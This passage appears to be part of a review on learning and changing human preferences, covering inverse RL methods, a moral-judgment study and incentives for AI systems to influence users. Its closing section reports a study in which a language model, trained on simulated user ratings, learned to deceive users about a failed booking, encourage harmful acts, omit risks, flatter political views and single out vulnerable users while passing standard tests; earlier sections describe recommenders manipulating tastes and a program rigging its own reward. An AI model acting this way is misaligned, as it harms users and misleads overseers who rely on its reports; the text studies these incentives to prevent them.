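Here $u_k$ is the $k$-th map and $\alpha_{k,t}$ its weight at time $t$. The random step $\epsilon_k$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the weights drift slowly while the maps stay fixed. With two maps and 20 time steps, the model has 294 numbers to estimate, compared with 2,540 for a separate reward at every location and time step.

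The algorithm starts with random maps and weights. It first holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps to make the recorded moves more probable, assuming that a mouse usually but not always takes the most rewarding route. It then holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights, with a penalty for large jumps, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. Ashwood and colleagues chose the number of maps, the discount factor and $\sigma$ by testing many values on held-out trips.

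In a first test on 200 simulated trips across a 5 × 5 grid with known rewards, dynamic IRL recovered both the maps and the drifting weights. For the thirsty mice, fitting the model to 160 trips from a selected set of 200 similar ones produced a water map and a home map. The water port was more rewarding at first, but home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice, the method produced a home map and an "explore" map, which gave many places in the maze a positive reward but made home unattractive. In both groups, dynamic IRL predicted held-out trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

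These results show that a fixed reward describes the mice badly, but the method needs many similar trips, which a person's life rarely provides. It estimates one set of weights for all trips, so the weight on water five seconds after entry is the same every time. Ashwood and colleagues therefore had to select similar trips, and they say the method needs more than a hundred of them, whereas a record of how one person's tastes changed over ten years would count as only one.

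Assuming slow drift also affects the answer. If the log-odds in the A-and-B example follow the same kind of random walk, with $\sigma = 0.1$, a sudden drop from +1.39 to −1.39 lowers the log-probability by about 384, ten times what the two-period fit gained. Spreading the same drop evenly over 100 choices lowers it by only 3.8. The estimate would therefore show her preference changing gradually even if she had changed her mind overnight.

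### Rewards that switch

A different approach allows sudden changes between a few reward functions. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes that the animal always has one of several hidden intentions, and that the chance of each next intention depends only on the present one. The paper compares this model with dynamic IRL on the same mouse trips. However, out of ten runs from different starting points, it analyses the one with the best score on the test data, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

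A mouse that has just drunk is likely to want something else, so its next goal depends on more than its current one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, a method that allows for this. Each mode has its own reward, and the chance of switching modes depends on the animal's location. The reward within a mode can also depend on the last few locations, so arriving at the water port and staying there can have different values.

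Nobody observes the modes, so SWIRL alternates between guessing them and fitting the rewards. This procedure is called expectation–maximisation:

1. For each mode, compute the policy that goes with the current estimate of its reward.
2. For each moment, compute the probability of each mode, given everything the animal did before and afterwards.
3. Adjust the rewards and switching chances to make the recorded behaviour more probable, with each moment counting towards a mode in proportion to that mode's probability.
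4. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

To illustrate the second step, suppose the A-and-B chooser picks A 80% of the time in one mode and 20% in the other, and has a 5% chance of switching modes before each new choice.

| Choice | Probability of the A mode before it | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% |
| A | 77% | 93% |
| B | 89% | 66% |
| B | 65% | 31% |

After two As, a single B is more likely to be an exception than a switch, but after a second B, a switch is more likely. Each estimate in this table uses only the choices made up to that point. SWIRL also works backwards from the last choice, so if she kept picking B, it would give a higher probability to a switch at the first B.

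Ke and colleagues generated 200 trips on a 5 × 5 grid where a port gave water only once per visit. Only the full version of SWIRL, with location-dependent switching and a reward that depends on the last two locations, recovered the true rewards accurately. They then fitted 80% of 238 stretches of the thirsty mice's labyrinth data, each 500 steps long. The full version predicted the held-out data better than a fixed reward and three simpler versions, one of which is equivalent to the multi-intention method. It learned separate modes for water, home and exploring. In the exploring mode, the learned reward for a mouse already at the port was higher for leaving (1.0) than for staying (0.4), which makes sense because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

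A history-dependent reward made SWIRL worse at predicting held-out data in a second dataset, which recorded mice wandering around an empty arena. The states were nine kinds of behaviour, such as sniffing and grooming. Ke and colleagues suggest that the predictions may have been worse because they had merged repeated behaviours into single steps, which left the steps with very different lengths. They also read the result as evidence that these rewards depend only on the present, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

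SWIRL handles history by adding past locations to the state, as in the earlier example of thirst. The computation grows quickly, since two locations in the labyrinth already make 16,129 combinations and three make about 2 million. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of the trip so far. The method, PRISM, uses this summary to estimate the probability of each intention.

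One test of PRISM used a simulated agent that grows frustrated. Every time the agent hits a barrier, its chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. PRISM tracked the hidden count of collisions and predicted held-out moves best, though the multi-intention method was almost as accurate. On the labyrinth data, PRISM reached a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL with two locations. If these are natural logarithms per step, PRISM assigned a typical recorded move a probability of about 52%, compared with about 48% for SWIRL.

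This comparison may favor PRISM for two reasons. Sheng and colleagues compared it only with the two-location version of SWIRL, although Ke and colleagues had found that SWIRL predicts better with three or four locations. Also, PRISM's network receives each action as an input when it estimates the intention behind it. If the test score uses those estimates unchanged, PRISM's predictions were based partly on the actions being predicted.

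Most of these methods represent history by recent locations or a network's internal summary, and neither is easy to read as a rule. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer a reward machine directly from an expert's behaviour. For the diner who wants dessert last, the goal would be to recover the machine's nodes from her meals. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), the model first learns time-varying weights on recurring patterns of behaviour, then converts them into reward weights. The conversion needs the value of every possible future state, so the researchers could check the recovered rewards only in settings with separate, countable states.

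### Giving old answers less weight

Developers of language models mostly have comparisons between answers instead of paths through a maze. A common way to train on them is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model to agree with the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO to preferences that drift. It multiplies the influence of a comparison made at time $t$ by

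$$\gamma^{\,T-1-t}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The latest comparison, at $T-1$, has full weight, and earlier ones count for less and less. This discount runs backwards over data, unlike the $\gamma$ of an MDP, which discounts future rewards.

In the A-and-B example, the fitted probability of choosing A becomes the weighted share of her past choices that were A. The table assumes that she spread her choices of A and B evenly within each period. Its last column gives the number of equally weighted choices that would produce an equally precise estimate.

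| $\gamma$ | Estimated chance of A now | Equivalent number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 |
| 0.99 | 36% | 152 |
| 0.97 | 23% | 65 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 39 |

Stronger discounting brings the estimate close to her recent 20% but leaves less data behind it. If someone's preferences never changed, discounting only adds noise to the estimate. The best $\gamma$ therefore depends on how fast preferences drift, which the developer also has to estimate. Discounting also works badly for recurring preferences. If someone likes ice cream only in summer, the evidence for that taste loses weight every winter, while a switching model could keep the taste as a mode and return to it in June.

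The method optimises for recent preferences, which is a disputed choice, as the comparison of objectives showed. In Alice's case, a small enough $\gamma$ makes the method favour the burger, even if the assistant talked her into it. The faster the method adapts, the sooner it adopts preferences that the system produced.

### Inferring trade-offs among objectives

Sometimes the objectives stay the same and only their relative importance changes. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone waiting in a queue who at first cares about fairness but comes to justify cutting in line as hunger grows and time runs out. In the paper's method, Dynamic Preference Inference, an agent receives a separate reward for each objective and must infer how much weight to give each one at the moment.

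1. A recurrent network reads the agent's recent states, including such things as its energy and the time left, and produces a probability distribution over sets of weights. The weights in each set add up to 1.
2. The agent draws several sets from this distribution and keeps the one with the highest predicted weighted reward.
3. A second network chooses an action that suits both the current state and those weights.
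4. After acting, the agent trains both networks on the results. Extra terms in the training pull the weights towards equality unless the evidence is strong, and towards the objectives on which the agent is currently doing well.

Cao and colleagues tested this in a queue, a maze and simulated movement tasks where events changed the objectives partway through. They report that their agent performed better after such changes than agents that used fixed weights or chose weights by a simple rule.

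Here the agent infers its own priorities without using any person's choices. It treats a set of weights as more probable if those weights give its recent results a high score. Suppose the agent expects a total of 2 for fairness and 6 for energy. Equal weights give a score of 4, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 5.6, so the evidence favours giving energy more weight. One of the extra terms favours weights in proportion to the totals, here 0.25 and 0.75. Cao and colleagues explain that this term discourages the agent from caring about objectives it can't currently attain.

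That may be a sensible way for a robot to avoid wasting effort, but it would be a mistake to estimate what a person wants this way. If the shops near Alice stopped selling vegetables, we would conclude by the same reasoning that she now cared less about her health. To learn a person's changing trade-offs, the method would have to use evidence from her choices instead of the agent's returns, and that evidence is also limited.

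### What choices can identify

Economists have studied these limits in work on dynamic discrete choice, which estimates preferences from people's decisions over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews this work together with IRL and shows that the two fields arrived at nearly the same model. In both, people choose by the Boltzmann formula, and the utility of each action is its value, including its later consequences. Rawat and Rust write $1/\sigma$ instead of $\beta$, so a larger $\sigma$ means choices look more random.

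Economics and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) explain the randomness in people's choices differently. In the economic model, a person always picks the best option, but she knows things that the observer doesn't, such as that she slept badly. Many IRL methods instead give the agent a direct preference for varying its actions. Both explanations lead to the same formula for choice probabilities, so we can't tell from someone's choices which one is right. But the explanation matters when deciding whether someone's preferences have changed. If she picks A on Monday and B on Friday, an economist can attribute the switch to a passing circumstance and assume that her reward function stayed the same.

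Rawat and Rust describe identification as a basic problem for both fields, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If she chooses A 80% of the time, we learn only that the difference in value between A and B is 1.39 times $\sigma$. If her share of A then falls to 60%, she may like A less, or her preferences may be the same and her choices more random, with a $\sigma$ about 3.4 times as large. A fall to 20% is more informative, because more randomness can bring the share down towards 50% but never below it, so something must have reversed the order of the two options.

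But her choices can also change while her reward function stays the same. Suppose A gives a reward of 10 now and B gives a reward of 20 after one step, and let $\sigma = 1$. With a discount factor of 0.43, B is worth 8.6 to her and she picks A about 80% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.57, B is worth 11.4 and she picks A about 20% of the time. Her rewards are the same in both periods, but she has become more patient. A change in her beliefs can produce exactly the same shift in her choices, for example if B instead gives 20 immediately with some probability and she raises her estimate of that probability from 0.43 to 0.57.

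These explanations predict different choices in new situations. If patience explains her choices, removing the delay would make her choose B almost every time. If she simply came to like B more and never minded the delay, her share of B would stay at 80%. Economists care about such predictions because they want to know how people would respond to policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust cite a model of the Danish car market that estimated drivers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars and then calculated what would happen under other taxes. Such calculations usually assume that the new policy would not change people's preferences.

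Even if everyone agrees about an agent's patience and beliefs, its behavior doesn't determine some quantities. Ashwood and colleagues note that adding a constant to all rewards at a time step leaves the policy unchanged. When rewards vary over time, this constant can differ between steps. The fitted rewards can therefore show that a mouse prefers home to water at the tenth second, but not whether it is better off then than at the first second. An objective that adds up real-time reward needs this comparison.

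The time-varying methods also assume that the agent doesn't foresee changes in its own reward function. In the equations of Ashwood and colleagues, the mouse plans at each moment as if its present reward function would last forever, and SWIRL computes the policy for each mode in the same way. This assumption is probably adequate for a mouse on a short trip. But people do foresee such changes, and some act on them, as Alice may have done with her first instruction. A model without foresight could explain that instruction only by an immediate reward for giving it.

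### Changed minds and noisy answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked how much people's moral judgments really change over a short time. In their study, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, participants repeatedly decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. Eight features described each patient:

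- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before the diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- level of obesity
- hours per week the patient could work afterwards
- years on the waiting list
- chance that the body would reject the kidney

The researchers invited people to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, over up to two weeks. Every session repeated six comparisons, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people would not recognise them. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were tied. In the hardest two, four features favoured each patient. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed all the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

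For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues measured how often participants differed from their own most common answer. On average this happened 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and less often for the two easiest. Participants were less consistent if they used more of the features or took longer to answer. The researchers conclude from these associations that the inconsistency is not just random noise.

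The link with difficulty doesn't establish that anyone's preferences changed, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts it even for people with fixed preferences, whose answers vary most when two options are nearly equal. Someone who always has an 80% chance of choosing patient A will choose the other patient about 20% of the time, even though her preferences never change. Disagreement that grows with the time between two answers would be better evidence of change, since pure noise should be as large after an hour as after a week.

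Keswani and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. They fitted a simple model to each participant's answers from each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), though statistically significant. Sixty noisy answers aren't enough to estimate eight weights precisely, so the models would disagree somewhat even if a participant's preferences hadn't changed.

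The researchers then split participants at the median on both measures, the consistency of their repeated answers and the stability of their models.

| Repeated answers | Models across sessions | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Consistent | Unstable | 49 | Came to use fewer features |
| Inconsistent | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
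| Inconsistent | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their importance |

The pattern in the last row is based partly on a measure that adds up squared changes between sessions. This sum can't fall, so an upward trend was certain, and only its size is informative.

Inconsistent participants were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural Bradley–Terry model and an ordinary neural network for each participant, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. The Bradley–Terry models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. For GPT-2 the difference was 5 points, but it made errors more often than the individual models in all four groups.

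To test whether predictions become less accurate over time, the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, ten questions at a time. In the group unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically significant when the model was trained on session 1, 3 or 4, and just missed significance for session 2. The trend was smaller in the other groups. This difference may partly come from the grouping, because the researchers had placed people in the unstable group based on how much their models differed between the same sessions. Still, constant noise is unlikely to explain errors that rise over time, so some of these participants probably did change how they decided.

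It remains unclear why they changed. Someone who uses fewer features in the fifth session may have worked out what matters to her, in which case a system should follow her later answers. Or she may just be tired of answering questions, in which case her earlier answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations and conclude that choices alone can't distinguish them, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons. Their participants were members of the public judging invented patients over a few days, so the study can't show how a transplant doctor's judgment develops over a career.

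### How the question changes the answer

People's answers can also change with how they are asked. An RLHF algorithm assumes a way that people turn a reward function into comparisons, and if that assumption is wrong, the algorithm learns the wrong reward. Most researchers respond by looking for a more realistic assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead tried to get people to answer in the way the algorithm assumes, without changing their underlying reward function.

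In one study, people compared pairs of short clips from a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of rewards within the clip. Another assumption is that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

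Suppose two clips each show a car making three moves, starting six moves from the goal. In the first, the car picks up a coin but ends seven moves from the goal. In the second, it drives straight towards the goal and ends three moves away.

| | Coin clip | Direct clip | Predicted chance of preferring the coin clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 | 73% |
| Regret | 3 | 0 | 5% |

Both predictions use the same reward function and the same logistic formula. If people judge by regret but an algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, it might infer from their rejection of the coin clip that they dislike coins. A third model in the study, based on the change in expected return, makes the same predictions as regret unless chance affects where a move leads. In that case, good luck counts in a driver's favor under the third model but not under regret.

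The researchers tried three ways to influence people's answers. In separate experiments, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, taught people beforehand to judge by one of the two measures, and changed only the wording of the question. The first two methods brought answers close to whichever model the researchers were aiming for. Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because anyone who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Teaching is more practical but may not carry over well. When people had to apply their training to a new task, their answers failed to match one of the models, possibly because the effort tired them. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

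These experiments concern sequences of decisions, whereas most RLHF for language models compares single answers, for which the preference models largely coincide. The researchers therefore expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks. They can also more easily claim that the underlying reward stayed fixed in a game with published points than in moral or political questions. Someone who learns to judge medical advice by its long-term consequences may also change her preferences about medicine, and researchers could not tell from her answers whether she had.

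Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that people change their answers when they believe an AI system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach the system a norm. The person in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning teaches her robot in a similar way. A method that treats these answers as ordinary preferences could record a change in preferences when users have only learned what their ratings are for.

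The first 100 choices in the A-and-B example might likewise be answers to "Which of these do you like more?" and the next 100 answers to "Which of these would be better for you?" A switching model would fit them well and show a change of reward at choice 101. Developers can check for this by continuing to ask a random half of people the old question after introducing the new one. If only the answers to the new question differ from the earlier answers, the wording explains the difference.

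## Checking whether training rewards a system for changing people

A randomised comparison can show that a recommender has shifted its users' tastes, but not whether further training would shift them more. That depends on whether the training objective rewards changing people. If it does, better training will tend to change them more. Carroll and colleagues define a test for this incentive that uses a model of how people change and does not require a deployed system.

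### The test

The test has four steps:

1. Take the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, as the baseline.
2. Work out the natural reward evolution, which is the probability of each sequence of reward parameters under that policy.
3. Find every policy that is optimal under the chosen objective.
4. Compare each optimal policy with inaction.

The objective creates an influence incentive if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

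$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Bob stays natural for all three steps under inaction. The only optimal policy under real-time reward shows him the conspiracy theories every time, so he is natural at the first step and influenced at the next two. Real-time reward therefore creates an influence incentive, but initial reward doesn't, because its only optimal policy for the natural Bob is inaction.

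The word "every" in the definition matters when policies tie. If the natural Bob valued being left alone at 33⅓ instead of 10, leaving him alone and converting him would both earn 100 over three steps. Under the definition, there would then be no incentive to change him, although training could still produce the policy that converts him. A cautious developer would want to know whether even one optimal policy changes people.

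The test identifies influence incentives whether the influence is good or bad. A tutor whose best policy gets a pupil to enjoy mathematics has an influence incentive, and so does a system that keeps a man from drifting into conspiracy theories on his own. Any difference in the probabilities counts, however small.

Inaction is also hard to define for a recommender, because it has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, since a site that ranks items by upvotes would probably show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If the default feed were full of clickbait, a system that served clickbait would pass the test, and one that switched readers to news would fail it.

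Nobody can list all the optimal policies of a large language model. Developers can compare one trained system with a baseline, but this only shows that the system influences people. To find out whether the training objective encourages this influence, they can train from the same starting point and check whether influence grows as the training reward rises.

### Why long horizons favour influence

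A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system that plans three steps ahead can't discover a form of influence that takes five. It also leaves more time for influence to increase reward. This is why real-time reward favours converting Bob only from the third step on.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for what they call two-reward models. In these models, the person starts with one reward parameter and a particular action changes it to a second one for good. There are finitely many states, and chance plays no part. (Bob's model doesn't qualify, because he returns to his natural self when the system leaves him alone.) Let $\bar{r}$ be the long-run average of real-time reward per step. The condition is

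$$\bar{r}(\text{after influence}) - \max \bar{r}(\text{without influence}) > \varepsilon$$

for some positive $\varepsilon$. If it holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 5 each evening for helping its user without changing her tastes. It could instead spend ten evenings changing them, with a reward of 1 each evening, and then get 5.5 every evening after that. Changing her tastes loses 40 in reward at first and gains 0.5 on each later evening, so it gives a higher total once the horizon exceeds 90 evenings. The proof uses the same idea. In a finite model without chance, a fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle, so it has a long-run average reward, which the initial loss doesn't affect. If the influencing policy has a higher average than another policy, it eventually overtakes that policy and its lead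 keeps growing. Since there are finitely many policies to beat, some horizon is long enough to beat them all.

The theorem doesn't include a length for that horizon. If the assistant gained only 0.01 an evening, the horizon would have to exceed 4,000 evenings. The theorem also leaves out discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ten poor evenings lose about 26 points and all the later gains together add about 1.7, so the change does not increase total discounted reward over any horizon. It can do so only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.988. The condition also compares points awarded by two different selves, which is the most disputed feature of real-time reward.

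Influence may also yield more total reward than inaction only at intermediate horizons. In another example from the paper, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the reward becomes negative.

| Horizon | Total from inaction | Total from influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

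Influence is optimal from 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested only at 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive for it.

### Clickbait and short horizons

Some influence brings a high reward immediately but causes harm later. In the earlier clickbait example, the reader first valued clickbait at 10 and proper news at 8, but valued everything at 2 after one piece of clickbait.

| Steps planned | News throughout | Clickbait from the start | News, then clickbait at the last step |
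|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 24 | 14 | 26 |

The myopic system serves clickbait immediately. A system with a fixed period of three steps waits until the last step, because the loss of trust then comes after the period ends. If the system makes a new plan at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never serves it.

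This example also shows that the formal test misses changes caused by the last action, because the sequence of reward parameters stops at $\theta_{H-1}$, the one the reader holds when the last step begins. With a horizon of one step, the sequence contains only $\theta_0$, which no action can alter. To detect clickbait, a developer has to compare reward parameters over the whole time the reader will use the site, even if the system plans only one step ahead.

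Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They warn that a horizon long enough to reveal the drawbacks of clickbait may also be long enough to reveal the benefits of making people addicted. They say it is still an open question whether recommenders in use have found such strategies.

A system's horizon isn't always clear. In 2016, YouTube chose one video at a time, but it did so by predicting how long the person would keep watching in that session, including any later videos. When developers repeatedly retrain such a predictor on data from its latest version, they are in effect evaluating a policy and then improving it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this process reaches the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning if the predictions are accurate enough. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get,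 users change, and real sites filter and reorder the results. Still, the horizon to use in the test is probably the longest period that the metric covers.

### Which objective a training method resembles

To apply the test, a developer must know which objective the training pursues. Few training methods specify whose evaluation counts, but the time at which people give feedback often settles it. Carroll and colleagues match common methods to their objectives roughly as follows:

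| Training method | Who evaluates, and when | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks | The user, at each click | Real-time reward |
| Chatbot trained on the sum of ratings given after each message | The user, at each message | Real-time reward |
| Standard RLHF, counting each word or word fragment as a step | An annotator, after reading the whole answer | Final reward |
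| Standard RLHF, counting each answer as a step | An annotator, for that answer only | Myopic reward |
| Reward model learned once, frozen, then optimised over long conversations | The user, before the conversations | Initial reward |

RLHF appears twice because the match depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the annotator's opinion can shift as she reads, and only her final opinion affects the reward. Training then favours answers that win her over, for example through flattery, a confident tone or omissions. If the whole answer is one step, training does not reward an answer for its effect on how she responds to later ones. Both descriptions can apply to the same system, which may be good at pleasing her with the current answer without accounting for what she will want later.

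Standard RLHF gives a system an incentive to influence its annotators, who are usually paid workers and not its users. If the system is trained on users' own ratings, the incentive is to influence the users.

Freezing a reward model prevents anyone from influencing it but doesn't necessarily make it safer. If developers trained it while the reader still trusted the site, it gives clickbait a reward of 10 every time, even after she loses that trust. Over three steps, clickbait earns 30 and news earns 24, and the gap widens over longer horizons.

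The table relies on three simplifications:

- The state contains enough information to reveal the person's current reward parameter. A long history of clicks may do this. A chat transcript says little about the annotator who reads it.
- People in the same state and with the same reward parameter change in the same way.
- The training data cover the situations and reward parameters that later users will start with.

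When Carroll and colleagues treat each word in RLHF as a step, they also have to assume that annotators return to the same frame of mind before each answer. In practice, a reward model combines judgments from many people in different moods. They compare the result to privileging the reward function of a single self who may not exist, which can still create incentives to influence people. The table is therefore better evidence of which incentives to look for than of which ones a given product has.

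### Changing the person or changing the evidence

A system that learns its reward while it acts can sometimes get an easier reward without changing anyone. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password. The algorithm benefits when she enters the right password, so it has a reason to tell her what it is.

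They describe a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function $R$ a probability, based on the history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if it only discovers facts that were settled before the agent acted. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ for each possible environment $\mu$ such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

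The agent's actions can then affect how much it learns about the environment, but not which reward function is correct there. A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over what it might observe, does not depend on its choice of policy, and *riggable* otherwise.

In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child will earn a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function or 1 under the doctor's. The expected reward depends on what the child knows about its parents.

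| What the child knows | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is equally likely to be either, independently of the other's | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

In the second case, the parents may disagree, so the child's career depends on which parent it asks. But the child can't tell in advance which parent will give the easier answer, so it has no reason to prefer asking one over the other. In the third case, the child can tell, so it can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

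A riggable process can make an agent act against every reward function it is considering. Suppose we add to the example that asking the mother loses the child 5 points under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 5 is more than 1. Yet this choice scores 5 points lower than asking the father under both the banker's and the doctor's functions.

An unriggable learning process can still allow some manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin flip and is supposed to win with that colour. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the program swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the program will get more reward on average if it swaps them, because losing at chess on purpose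 is much easier than winning.

The parents' opinions stay the same in all three versions of the career example, but in a DR-MDP the system can change the person herself. Preventing a system from manipulating its learning process does not prevent it from manipulating the person, or vice versa. If an assistant learns what Derek wanted on 1 January from records it can't alter, its learning process is uninfluenceable, but the assistant may still turn him into an unhappy poet. An assistant that always measures a user's current tastes perfectly can rig the learning process by changing those tastes. A leading question may change a user's answer without changing what she wants.

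A developer could try to separate these cases by having someone else ask the user a neutral question later. If her answer to the assistant has changed but her answer to the other person hasn't, the assistant probably affected only the evidence.

### Finding incentives in a causal diagram

Another approach is to look for incentives in the structure of a problem, drawn as a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one for its utility and one for each other relevant variable. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use these diagrams to determine which variables an agent may have an incentive to observe and which to control.

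The basic check for control is whether a path of arrows leads from the decision to the utility through the variable in question. On a site rewarded for clicks, the choice of post affects a reader's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks on, so the site may have an incentive to change her opinions. If the designer instead rewards the clicks predicted from the opinions she held beforehand, no arrow leads from her new opinions to the reward.

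The 2019 definition is met if an agent could get more utility by being able to set a variable however it liked. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this includes variables the agent can't influence. For example, a program that plans picnics would benefit from controlling the weather, but its decisions don't affect the weather. The newer definition of a control incentive is meant to cover only what the agent's decision can bring about.

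The diagram's arrows have to be right, and data about behaviour may not be enough to establish them. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that predict the same data under any policy but imply different incentives. For example, suppose a post always changes its readers' opinions in the same way. Readers might then click because of their new opinions or because the post has an attractive headline, and the log would look the same in both cases. The site has an incentive to change opinions only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to change some readers' opinions by other means and see whether their clicks change too.

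The test from Carroll and colleagues finds incentives that this method leaves out. When Derek's assistant maximises initial reward, his later dislike of poetry contributes nothing to the reward. No path to the reward runs through his changed preferences, so the diagram shows no incentive to control them. But every optimal policy changes them, so Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive. They would even count an objective that rewards only random behaviour, if behaving randomly changed people.

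The narrower definition is useful because it predicts how a system would respond if developers tried to stop it from changing people. If they found a way to keep Derek happy while he wrote, his assistant would lose no reward and have no incentive to resist. A site that profits from changed opinions would have an incentive to find another way to change them. But Derek is just as miserable when his misery is only a side effect, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that side effects are generally harmless. They cite a simulated recommender from earlier work in which side effects could not safely be ignored.

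Removing the arrow from new tastes to the reward may not be enough either, because tastes affect what people do. This is why, in the cooking game, a robot that maximises the player's initial reward keeps her away from the onions. It has an incentive to control her tastes even though its reward model is frozen. The formal definitions in *Agent Incentives* cover a single decision, but a chatbot makes a new decision with every message, so the theory would have to be extended to apply to a long conversation.

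### Language models trained on simulated users

These methods predict what training might encourage. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it happens with a real language model and simulated users. Micah Carroll, the lead author of the DR-MDP paper, shares first authorship, so this is not an independent test of his ideas. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers trained the model on conversations with especially high or low ratings, then collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

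| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted by drugs, violence or theft | Supporting the temptation | To encourage it and even give advice on how to do it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
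| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model had behaved well in nearly all these situations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as the reward increased. An early trial with another training algorithm gave similar results. These findings support the claim that the objective caused the behaviour.

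In the first situation, the researchers then made only some users reward bad advice. The descriptions of these vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This problem is easy to miss, because a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

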